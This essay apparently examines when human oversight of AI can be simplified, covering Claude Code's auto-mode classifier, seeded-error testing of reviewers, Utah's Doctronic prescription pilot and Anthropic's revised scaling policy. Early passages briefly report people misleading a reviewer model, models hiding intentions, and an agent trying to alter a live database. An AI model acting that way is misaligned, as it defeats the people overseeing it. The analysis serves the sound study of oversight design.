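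The sandbox limits what a mistaken approval can affect, because most actions never leave it, but it does not protect the project itself. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests would never reach Codex's reviewer, because they happen inside the workspace, where the agent needs no permission. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that people have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it would not reliably stop a model that was hiding its intentions.

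### When a person should still decide

Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Anthropic said in its March post that auto mode was no substitute for this review.

This advice works only if the review is careful. In manual mode, the user decides instead of the classifier, so switching to it removes the classifier's protection. Suppose a developer catches 95% of dangerous commands when she reads the prompt and 5% when she clicks by reflex. To match a classifier that catches 89%, she would have to read about 93% of the prompts. She might manage that for a dozen commands during a database change, but probably not for every command all week.

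Some of Anthropic's customers make this distinction themselves. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode and checking each action by hand when a session involves live systems. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but reviews comments on colleagues' work before Claude sends them. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples are weak evidence of how many users are as careful.

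A user who has to remember to switch modes may not notice when a session becomes risky. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that went too far in trying to finish its task and attempted to alter a live database. Claude Code also lets users write rules in advance that require a prompt for particular actions, even in auto mode. The user then sees a few prompts about actions that matter, without approving every file edit.

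Such a rule only returns the decision to the user, who may still approve the action. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about actions that went beyond their request, they approved 133 of 199. A rule that blocks an action outright is safer when the action should never happen. Nuro's engineers use such rules for the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it, so that safety doesn't depend on the classifier or a tired user making the right decision.

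## What evidence would validate a simplified oversight procedure for an AI system?

Anthropic's experiment tested each person on a single planted command. An organisation that wants to shorten its oversight procedure needs to know how its own staff perform, over months, on the kinds of mistake its AI system makes.

In an invented example, 100 doctors at a clinic each send patients 20 letters a week, which an AI system drafts from the patients' records. The full procedure takes about eight minutes: the doctor first reads the record, then compares every statement in the draft with it and checks the doses and follow-up appointments. The clinic is considering a two-minute version in which the doctor checks only the patient's name, the doses and the follow-up appointments.

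### Measuring current practice

The clinic first has to find out how often doctors carry out the full procedure. Software can log whether a doctor opened the record before approving the letter, which approval counts don't show. These logs give an upper limit on adherence, because a doctor has to open the record to compare the letter with it, but may open it and only glance at it.

Detection is harder to measure. Two senior doctors could independently check 1,000 drafts against the records and note every harmful error before the usual reviewers see them. The doctors could later stop any faulty letter that a reviewer approves. At eight minutes per reading, the two doctors would need about 267 hours in total. If 20 of the drafts (2%) contained a harmful error and the usual reviewers caught 15 of them, their detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%.

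That is a lot of work for such an imprecise answer, but it is worth doing once because it shows which errors the system makes. To measure the detection rate precisely, the clinic needs to add known errors, called seeded errors, to the drafts.

### Four ways to handle the same letters

The clinic should then compare four arms (groups of doctors working under different conditions). The 90%, 26% and 50% in this table are the detection rates from the invented hospital discussed earlier, and the 5% is the share of errors that a secretary might notice before posting a letter.

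| Arm | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Full procedure, supervised | 90% |
| Full procedure, as practised | 26% |
| Simplified procedure, as practised | 50% |
| No review | 5% |

In the supervised arm, a supervisor makes sure doctors carry out every step. The 64-point gap between supervised and ordinary use of the full procedure is the loss from poor adherence. If the gap were small, simplifying the procedure to improve adherence would make little sense. If doctors caught few errors even under supervision, the procedure would need redesigning.

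The no-review arm shows whether the current review catches anything the secretaries would miss. Here the review raises the catch rate 21 points above what the secretaries achieve alone. To run this arm safely, the clinic can send drafts straight to the secretaries and have a doctor outside the trial read every letter in full before it is sent.

Switching to the simplified procedure would raise error detection from 26% to 50%, but detection would still be 40 percentage points lower than with the full procedure under supervision. A clinic that compared only the two procedures as practised would report that the new one nearly doubled detection, even though half of the errors still reached patients. That comparison is also easy to pass, since about 80 seeded errors per arm would give the clinic a 90% chance of detecting the improvement.

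The clinic should therefore set both a minimum detection rate and a minimum gain in advance. If it required a detection rate of 70%, the simplified procedure in the table would fail, even though it is much better than what doctors do now. The clinic might then test whether more time or a better screen layout could recover some of the 64 points lost to poor adherence.

Letters that doctors skip must count in the results for both procedures as practised, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

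### How airports plant fake weapons

Airports have long used seeded errors to test the people who screen baggage. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and screeners learn straight away whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many airports follow an EU regulation that requires screeners who catch too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

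Screeners at one airport caught 88% of the projected threats. But a projected threat can look wrong, for instance by seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had either a visible flaw of this kind or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

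The screeners had just spent an hour learning what such image flaws look like, so they may have noticed more than they would at work. When asked for a general impression, they rated only 14% of the images as artificial. Still, a screener who learns to look for these flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons.

A clinic's seeded errors could be too obvious in the same way. Suppose doctors catch 60% of real errors, but a third of the seeded ones are so obvious that every doctor catches them. The test would then show a detection rate of about 73%. Obvious errors also shrink the measured difference between procedures. If doctors really catch 50% of errors with the simplified procedure and 60% with the full one, the test would show a gap of less than seven points instead of ten, so the simplified procedure could pass a non-inferiority test more easily.

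The best source of seeded errors is the real errors that the senior doctors found. The clinic can copy these into similar letters and have the AI system rewrite the surrounding paragraph, so that a change of style doesn't reveal them. The clinic can then mix seeded and real errors and ask doctors outside the trial to tell them apart. If the doctors do much better than guessing, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

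Some of the errors in the evaluation should be omissions, such as a missing warning about a test result. Doctors are likely to overlook an omission unless they read the record, because nothing on the page looks wrong. An evaluation that included only wrong doses would make the simplified procedure look more effective than it is, because the procedure tells doctors to check the doses.

### Why people miss rare errors

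People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate rose four-fold when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported this effect in 2005. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

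*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews the likely reasons people miss more threats when threats are rare: they decide more quickly that nothing is there, look at fewer objects in each image, and need more convincing before they report a threat. Most of this research concerns images, so the size of the effect may differ for draft letters, but a doctor who has read 200 faultless drafts has the same reason to speed up.

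How often the clinic seeds errors can therefore affect the result. If 1% of drafts contain a real harmful error and the clinic seeds another 5%, doctors will meet errors six times as often as usual and may catch more of them. Seeding only 1% is more realistic but slower. The clinic may need about 1,350 seeded errors across the four arms (see below). With 2,000 letters a week, that would take about 67 weeks at 1% and just over 13 weeks at 5%.

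Feedback also changes how people perform. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. If the clinic tells doctors when they have missed a seeded error, the feedback becomes part of the procedure under test. The clinic then needs to give the same feedback in every arm where doctors review letters. It also needs to keep seeding errors after the trial, because the measured detection rate may no longer apply if it stops.

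The clinic also should not expect seeded errors to replace a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into the images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen them.

Even realistic seeded errors may give overly optimistic results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% among baggage screeners, whereas Riz à Porta and colleagues' screeners missed 12% of projected threats. The figures come from different tests and places, and some tests use far better-hidden weapons than others, but the gap is so large that a clinic should check its seeded results against the real errors in its audit.

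### Removing the errors again

A wrong dose seeded in a letter can kill a patient if the letter goes out, whereas a projected gun cannot hurt anyone because there is no gun in the bag. The clinic's software should therefore hold every seeded letter, whatever the doctor decides, and restore the original text. It should also immediately tell the doctor that the error was seeded, before she changes the prescription or mentions the false result to a nurse.

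She then has to review the original draft too, because she approved a different text. At the end of each day, someone should account for every seeded error by number. If one is missing, the clinic stops seeding until it finds the letter.

Letters to fictional patients would be safer, since there is nobody to harm, but they are easier to recognise, particularly for doctors who know their patients. A reasonable compromise is to use fictional patients for the most dangerous errors and real letters for the rest, and to add no errors to urgent letters.

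### How many errors the test needs

Suppose doctors catch 80% of errors with both the simplified procedure as practised and the full one under supervision, as the clinic hopes. The formula used for the infant trials then gives about 337 seeded errors per arm for a margin of ten percentage points, and about 1,345 for a margin of five.

If the share of errors caught falls from 80% to 70%, missed errors rise from 20 to 30 in every 100, an increase of half. A five-point fall increases them by a quarter. The clinic should state the margin both as a fall in percentage points and as a relative increase in missed errors. Patients' representatives should have a say in it, since patients bear the harm from missed errors.

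The formula assumes that the two procedures catch the same share of errors. If the simplified procedure catches 77% and the full one 80%, the simplified procedure's chance of passing with 337 errors per arm and a ten-point margin falls from 90% to about 60%. If it failed, the clinic would not know whether the procedure was too weak or the trial too small.

The numbers also assume that each seeded error provides separate evidence. Twenty errors that one doctor reviews reveal less than 20 errors reviewed by 20 doctors, because a careless doctor will miss many of hers. The usual correction multiplies the required number by:

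1 + (errors per doctor − 1) × share of the variation that lies between doctors

If each doctor reviews 20 seeded errors and 10% of the variation lies between doctors, the clinic would need 2.9 times as many errors per arm, about 977 instead of 337, and 49 doctors to review them. With 100 doctors, it could fill only two of the four arms. It could recruit other clinics, or rotate its doctors through the arms in random order and compare each doctor's results across arms. But after six weeks under supervision, a doctor may keep reading more carefully for a while, which would make the next arm look better than it is.

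### Harms too rare to count

If doctors catch all 300 of the most dangerous seeded errors, their true miss rate could still be about 1%. At a miss rate of exactly 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the result does not rule out rates slightly below 1%. In general, when there are no failures in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that doctors miss fewer than one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 seeded errors without a miss.

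Waiting for real harm is even less informative. The clinic sends about 100,000 letters a year. If a year passed without a fatal mistake, the true average could still be as high as three a year. No feasible trial in one clinic can show that a shorter review keeps such deaths rare enough, and the clinic would cause many deaths before it had enough data to compare two procedures.

The clinic needs separate safeguards against these harms that work even when the doctor misses the error. Software can block a letter whose dose differs from the prescription. The clinic can keep the full procedure for letters about cancer results or blood thinners. Waiting a few hours before posting gives staff time to withdraw a letter that contains a mistake.

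The clinic can test a fixed rule on every drug it prescribes, but it can't test a doctor's attention that way. The clinic should also keep safeguards like this unchanged when it shortens the review. Uber, by contrast, removed the second operator from cars whose emergency braking it had already switched off.

### When the AI system changes

The trial measures how well doctors catch the errors that one version of the AI system makes, but a new version may make different errors. In this invented example, doctors catch 90% of obvious errors, such as the wrong patient's name, and 30% of subtle ones, such as a missing test result.

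| Per 10,000 letters | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 70 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 30 | 40 |
| Detection rate | 72% | 42% |
| Errors that reach patients | 28 | 29 |

Although the new version makes half as many errors, patients receive slightly more faulty letters than before because the remaining errors are the ones doctors tend to miss. The detection rate might fall further because errors are now rarer. The clinic should therefore track how many errors reach patients per 10,000 letters, as well as the detection rate.

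When the model changes, the clinic should return to the full procedure until it has retested the simplified one. It can have the new version redraft a stored set of old cases and compare its kinds of error with those of the previous version. It can then seed the new kinds into current letters to see whether reviewers catch them. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 72% to 88%, which is precise enough to reveal a large drop but not a small one. The clinic can only do this if it knows that the model has changed, so its contract should require the supplier to notify it.

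Performance can also drift without an update, for example when doctors start prescribing a new drug. Someone, such as a system designer, therefore has to watch for drift across many letters and be able to have the system retrained. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight.

Doctors' reviewing habits also change over time. They relax once the routine is familiar, and they may learn what the seeded errors look like and warn each other about them. The clinic therefore needs to replace its seeded errors regularly. It also needs to repeat the measurement long after the novelty has worn off, because a three-month trial only shows how doctors review during the first three months.

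### Withdrawing review in stages

Even a successful trial leaves some doubt, so the clinic should reduce review gradually and decide beforehand what would make it restore the earlier level of review. Utah is taking a staged approach to prescription renewals with an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, that can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system verifies the patient's identity and medicine, then asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

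The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, for 12 months. It set out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

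Utah has since made phase one stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions by itself before it can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. This is sensible because the original list had 191 drugs, so a total of 250 prescriptions would have averaged little more than one per drug. Safe renewals of an allergy tablet are almost no evidence that the system can safely renew a blood thinner. Even 250 renewals in one group without a serious mistake would be compatible with a true rate of about one serious mistake in 80 renewals.

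### Utah's early results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate.

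The 97% figure is generous, because a second opinion could only raise it. Even so, neither doctor would have approved about one renewal in 33 on the information the AI had gathered. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. The State of Utah reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that an independent evaluation has begun.

How often doctors agree with the AI is also weak evidence of safety, since they may approve renewals by reflex. The written agreement sets no pass marks for the phase-one benchmarks, which are the share of requests the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Doctronic could learn more by mixing in a few deliberately bad recommendations, such as a renewal for a fictional patient who has just started a drug that interacts dangerously with the old one. If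 the doctors approved it, their agreement with the AI on real patients would be much weaker evidence of safety.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept it running, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill. This is a good answer to the board if the doctors examine the refills they approve.

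The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months of the system's operation. Doctronic had rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where its system and doctors disagreed. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

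The pilot also shows how easily a system can change during validation. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred to them for clinical reasons. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the system would then approve people it used to send to a doctor. The 91% figure includes no approvals of that kind. Under the agreement, such a change does not restart the three phases. A cautious regulator would put the newly approved cases back into phase one.

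Accounts also differ on how much review phase two involves. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a 10% sample, whereas the signed agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for 1,000 patients. If a mistake occurs in one renewal in 500, reviewing 1,000 renewals gives an 86% chance of seeing it, but reviewing 100 gives only an 18% chance.

### Rules for going back

Utah has adopted clearer rules for newer pilots that diagnose and treat patients, one of which prescribes creams for acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the office announced them in October 2026. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two independent doctors must at first approve every AI-generated prescription. A pilot can advance only if the doctors and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the system has missed no hard stops across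 hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that should make the system block the prescription or refer the patient to a person. After a critical failure or severe harm, every case returns to a doctor.

The requirement of no missed hard stops is a weak test when few patients should trigger one. If only 20 of 300 patients have a condition that should stop the system, a perfect record is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. The strength of the test depends on the number of patients with such a condition, which seeded cases could easily increase.

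The clinic could write similar rules for its letters. It might start with routine letters, such as normal blood results, and extend the simplified procedure to other kinds only after each has passed its own test. If a missed error caused serious harm, the clinic would return that kind of letter to full review while it investigated.

It also needs a rule for gradual decline. Suppose the clinic seeds 100 errors a month and returns to the full procedure if doctors catch fewer than 70. If the true detection rate stays at 80%, chance alone would trigger the rule in fewer than one month in 100. If the rate fell to 60%, the rule would be triggered in the first month about 97% of the time. A fall to 70% would trigger it in any given month only about 46% of the time, so the clinic might need several months to notice. Pooling the results over a quarter would help detect such small declines.

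Returning to full review has to be practical. If the clinic has already reassigned the time doctors used for it, they won't be able to resume it at short notice. The clinic should keep some of that time in reserve until the later stages have succeeded.

### Small losses add up

After one successful simplification, the clinic will probably want another. It might drop the check of the patient's name, then check doses only for certain drugs, and finally review only every second letter. If each version's detection rate only has to be within five percentage points of the previous version's, detection could fall from 80% to 75%, then to 70% and 65%, and every version would still pass. Missed errors would have risen from 20 to 35 in every 100.

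A loss of the full 15 points is unlikely if the trials are sound, because a version that is five points worse has only about a 2.5% chance of passing each time. But with 1,345 seeded errors per arm, a version that is two points worse would pass about half the time. A clinic that tries many small changes and keeps those that pass will therefore tend to accumulate losses, even though each trial looks reassuring. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep, and they face it when they test each new drug only against the latest approved one.

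The remedy is to compare every new version of the procedure with the original full procedure under supervision, and to allow a total drop in detection rate of five points instead of five points each time. If the first simplification has already lowered the rate by three points, the next may lower it by only two. To make this comparison, the clinic has to keep a few doctors working under the original procedure and test them on the current version of the AI system, because careful review may no longer achieve the earlier detection rate of 80%.

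## Is it right to lower a requirement because people do not meet it?

Suppose a good trial shows that a two-minute check of AI-drafted letters protects patients better than an eight-minute check that most doctors skip. Some people would still object to adopting the shorter check, because the doctors are capable of the full one, patients would be safest if doctors did it, and a hospital that settles for less seems to excuse those who don't. A trial cannot settle this objection, because the objection is about what people ought to do when someone predictably won't do their part. Philosophers have argued about a closely related question since the 1970s.

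### Professor Procrastinate

*Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) contains the best-known version of the standard example. A professor is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and worst if he accepted and never wrote it. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. He is able to write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Should he accept?

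Actualists think the professor should decline, because a person should choose the act that would lead to the best result, given what he would go on to do. Possibilists think he should accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) defines possibilism as the view that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts he can perform over his life. The two sides can agree about what the professor is able to do and what he will do, but they disagree about whether his future laziness affects what he ought to do now.

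Each view has an awkward consequence. Possibilists have to say that the professor ought to accept even if a missing review would ruin somebody's career. Actualists let him escape a duty just because he is lazy. In an extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but on the actualist view he ought to kill one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who try to keep part of the other view. They hold that the professor ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and write the review. He cannot do both, but if he said yes and wrote it, he would no longer have a reason to say no, so he can meet all his obligations.

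Holly Smith, who published the original version of the case in 1978, argued that what matters is whether the reviewer would write the review later if he wanted to now. This is a useful practical test. If he could ensure he finished by asking a colleague to chase him every week, he should accept the review and do that instead of declining.

### The editor's decision

A hospital manager who writes a rule for doctors is more like the journal's editor than the professor. The editor has to decide whom to invite, and she can't write the professor's review for him. If she knows he won't write it, she should invite somebody else. A possibilist can agree, because that is the best thing the editor herself can do.

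According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the possibilist Fred Feldman argued that an adviser should do the best she can, which may mean telling the professor to decline even though he ought to accept. A simpler example is a child who always does the opposite of what he is told, whom nobody should tell to turn right if many lives depend on his turning right.

A rule-maker can treat non-compliance as a fact more readily than an operator can, because the operator decides whether to comply. A doctor who says "I would only skim the letter anyway, so the short check is all I owe" is using her own choice as an excuse, since she could read the next letter properly. Her manager cannot read it for her, and so has more reason to take her skimming into account when setting the rule.

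But the manager does control staffing, deadlines and screen design. If she sets a target that leaves two minutes per letter, and then cites low adherence to an eight-minute check as a reason to shorten the check, she is making the professor's argument about her own conduct. She can take as given only the non-compliance that would remain after she took reasonable steps to reduce it.

Feldman accepted that the best advice may sometimes be false, which is a problem for a public rule. A hospital that tells doctors two minutes is enough, when it knows that eight would be safer, misleads both them and their patients. Possibilists can avoid this by distinguishing what people ought to do from what they ought to do if they won't do the first thing. WHO's protocol for sick infants has this form, because health workers must recommend hospital first. A hospital could likewise tell its doctors to compare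 every statement with the record, and that if they don't, they must at least check the doses.

### What needle exchanges show

Public health workers often face people who will not take the safest course. Harm reduction makes a risky activity less dangerous without requiring people to give it up. Needle exchanges, for example, give sterile needles to people who inject drugs, because sharing needles spreads HIV and hepatitis C. Stopping, usually with the help of treatment, would be healthier, and opponents have long feared that free needles would make people less likely to stop.

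Needle exchanges probably do reduce infections. Aspinall and colleagues combined the available studies in 2014 and found that the risk of catching HIV was about a third lower among people who used them, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 57% lower to 1% higher. This would not be enough to show that the exchanges are right if they also kept people injecting for longer.

Hagan and colleagues studied whether a needle exchange drew people away from drug treatment in Seattle in 2000. Over a year, new users of the exchange were about five times as likely to enter treatment as people who had never used it. Former users were about three and a half times as likely to have stopped injecting. The second figure is weak evidence, because people who stop injecting no longer need needles and so become former users. New users may also have already been looking for help. But if the exchange had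 drawn many people away from treatment, one would expect the opposite results.

Later evidence is less reassuring. In 2022, the economist Analisa Packham reported that after syringe exchanges opened in the United States during the opioid epidemic, HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18%, but opioid-related deaths rose. Places may open an exchange because their drug problem is already getting worse, which would make the exchange look more harmful than it is. Still, a programme can improve the outcome it targets and worsen others, so a hospital that shortens a check should also watch for harms the check was not designed to catch.

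The comparison with AI oversight fails in one important respect, because a clinic whose doctors won't check AI drafts can go back to writing the letters itself. A person with an addiction cannot easily stop, and a baby whose family refuses hospital still has an infection. Going back to writing the letters is the equivalent of the professor declining the invitation, and anyone who compares only a full check with a short one overlooks that option. The case for the short check is much stronger when the AI system does a lot of good, for instance by getting test results to patients weeks earlier.

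### Does a shorter check reward neglect?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences. If a hospital shortens every check that fewer than half its doctors carry out, doctors who dislike a check have a reason to skip it. They may also expect the hospital to shorten the next check.

However, an unenforced rule already rewards neglect. Under the eight-minute rule, a doctor who only clicks "approve" spends almost no time on a letter, while her careful colleague spends eight minutes. If the hospital introduces a two-minute check and enforces it, the careless doctor has to spend two more minutes on each letter, and the careful one may spend six fewer. The change therefore rewards neglect only if the hospital enforces the new rule as poorly as the old one.

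The hospital could also base the change on test results rather than low adherence, shortening a check only if the new version catches enough planted errors. Doctors would then gain nothing by skipping the old check, because that would not help the new one pass.

### Operators who could comply

Some operators who currently follow the full procedure may also switch to the shorter one. How much this matters depends on how many errors the shorter one catches. In an earlier invented example, doctors caught 90% of errors with the full check, 60% with the short one and 10% when they skimmed. A doctor who moves up from skimming to the short check therefore catches an extra 50% of errors, and one who moves down from the full check misses an extra 30%. If they all handle equally dangerous letters, the change does harm overall only if more than five doctors move down for every three who move up. But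 if the short check caught only 30% of errors, one doctor moving down would cancel out the gain from three moving up.

One remedy is to offer the shorter procedure only to operators who cannot carry out the full one. This excuses no one from a duty, since people generally accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A small rural hospital with no statistician, for example, cannot evaluate a predictive model. Professor Procrastinate would not qualify, because he has the time and the skill.

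It can be hard to tell whether an operator is unable to meet a requirement or has chosen not to. A hospital that dismissed its reviewers last year cannot review anything this year, but only because of its own choice. If operators were always exempt when they could not comply, hospitals would have a reason to make themselves unable to comply. A regulator could ask whether the operator could have kept the necessary staff at a reasonable cost, and what it is doing to get them back.

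People who cannot meet a requirement may have a duty to stop the activity it governs. Someone who cannot see well enough to drive, for example, has a duty not to drive, though no duty to see better. A hospital that can't oversee an AI system may likewise have a duty not to use it for risky work. Operators who are able but unwilling to follow the full procedure have the weakest claim to a lighter rule, but their patients may need it most, because otherwise nobody is checking the system.

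### People who did not choose the risk

The person who collects clean needles is mainly protecting himself, and has decided to accept the remaining risk. A programmer who turns off permission prompts on an isolated computer that holds only her own files is in a similar position, and stopping her would be intrusive. But if the computer is connected to her employer's customer database, the customers bear much of the risk without having been asked.

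Most human oversight protects people other than the operator. When a doctor checks a letter for two minutes instead of eight, she saves time and her patient bears the extra risk. This is a serious objection to letting operators decide how much checking is enough.

Patients may object that they did not agree to a shorter check, but this objection is weaker if the shorter check catches more errors in practice. They did not agree to doctors ignoring the full procedure either, and they probably believe that somebody reads their letters carefully. If they knew the real detection rates, many would prefer the shorter check. The hospital could tell them the rates and ask. It could also spend some of the time it saves on the letters where a mistake could do the most harm, so that patients share in the benefit.

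Patients whose careful doctors switched to the short check would still be worse off, and the average patient's gain does little for them. To protect these patients, the short check should only be a minimum.

### Anthropic relaxes its own commitment

All these objections came up in 2026, when Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Since 2023, the company had committed to pausing the training or delaying the release of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It also turned Anthropic's unilateral promise to protect its models against theft by the best-resourced attackers, including states, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

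Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also still requires it to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic also added a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months.

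The main reason the company gives is that if it paused while its competitors carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Like the editor, the company takes other people's non-compliance as given.

Karnofsky (2026), who helped develop the idea of such policies before he joined Anthropic and led the revision, gives further reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some of the old security goals did not motivate anyone because they were out of reach within the next few years unless the company stopped or drastically slowed its work. The goals also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because a finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold could have forced a very costly pause. He says he felt this pressure, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements. A strict rule can thus encourage people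 to find that it doesn't apply to them, much as an unwelcome checklist encourages them to tick boxes without doing the checks.

Karnofsky also doubts that any leading AI company would pause for long on its own because of such a policy. He works at Anthropic, so his prediction includes his own company, and he sounds like the professor predicting that he won't write the review. The comparison is only partly fair, because everyone agrees that the professor's best option is to accept and write the review. Karnofsky thinks that pausing alone would often be wrong, so he is not simply excusing Anthropic from its best option. Whether he is right about that matters more here than the dispute between actualists and possibilists.

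Critics mostly object to the broken promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people relied on the old commitments and that abandoning them makes future agreements between companies and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to drop it, but still wants the company held responsible for making the promise.

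Anthropic's defenders reply that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy. The previous version also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Karnofsky admits that people could easily mistake the policy for a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz points out that the old exception applied when another developer had crossed the threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to cross it first. He gives the company credit, however, for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule.

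Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that the change will spread. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and some may drop their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't expect those companies to pause anyway. Williams and Freund were negative about the new policy at first but became more positive, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company won't keep. They still wish Anthropic had promised more of what it can do alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

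Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of the new goals almost three months early, when it finished an automated system in October for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Karnofsky hoped achievable goals would lead to results like this. But the goal may also have been too easy, and Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

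*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A company can evidently pause without having promised to. Mowshowitz had said he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. It is too early to tell whether this pause qualifies, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

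The public bears much of the risk from these models, but Anthropic wrote the rule, has to follow it and benefits commercially from relaxing it. A hospital manager who shortens a check for her doctors has less of a conflict of interest, but even she should not be the only judge of whether the shorter check is good enough.

### Terms that both sides could accept

People who disagree about Professor Procrastinate could still agree on a simpler procedure if the full one remained the official standard. The possibilist would keep the duty to carry out the full procedure, and the actualist would get a rule that protects people in the meantime. They would still have to decide who qualifies for the simpler procedure, who finds out about it and when it ends.

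An operator should have to show that it cannot carry out the full procedure at a reasonable cost, and someone else should judge whether that is true. If an operator is merely unwilling, a regulator could impose the short check at once to protect patients and penalise the operator for neglecting the full procedure. Under Anthropic's policy, the company itself decides whether its competitors' behaviour justifies going ahead, without an outside judge of this kind. However, its board and an independent trust must approve the Risk Report when that argument plays a major role.

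The operator should also tell the people who bear the risk that it is using a lesser procedure, and publish how many errors that procedure catches. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed a similar duty for developers when it set out the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. According to Karnofsky, a developer that went ahead because its competitors had would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. He now thinks this wording was too strong, because there may be a long period when a company can't show that a risk is low but also can't convince anyone that it is high. Anthropic's Risk Reports can describe that uncertainty, which is useful as long as the company doesn't treat describing it as permission to continue.

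Finally, the permission should expire, perhaps after a year, unless the operator shows again that it needs the simplified procedure and that the procedure works. This limits moral hazard, because an operator that neglects the full procedure gets only temporary relief. It also obliges the operator to keep looking for ways to carry out the full procedure, such as better software or more staff. Anthropic's policy sets no date on which the old commitment returns.

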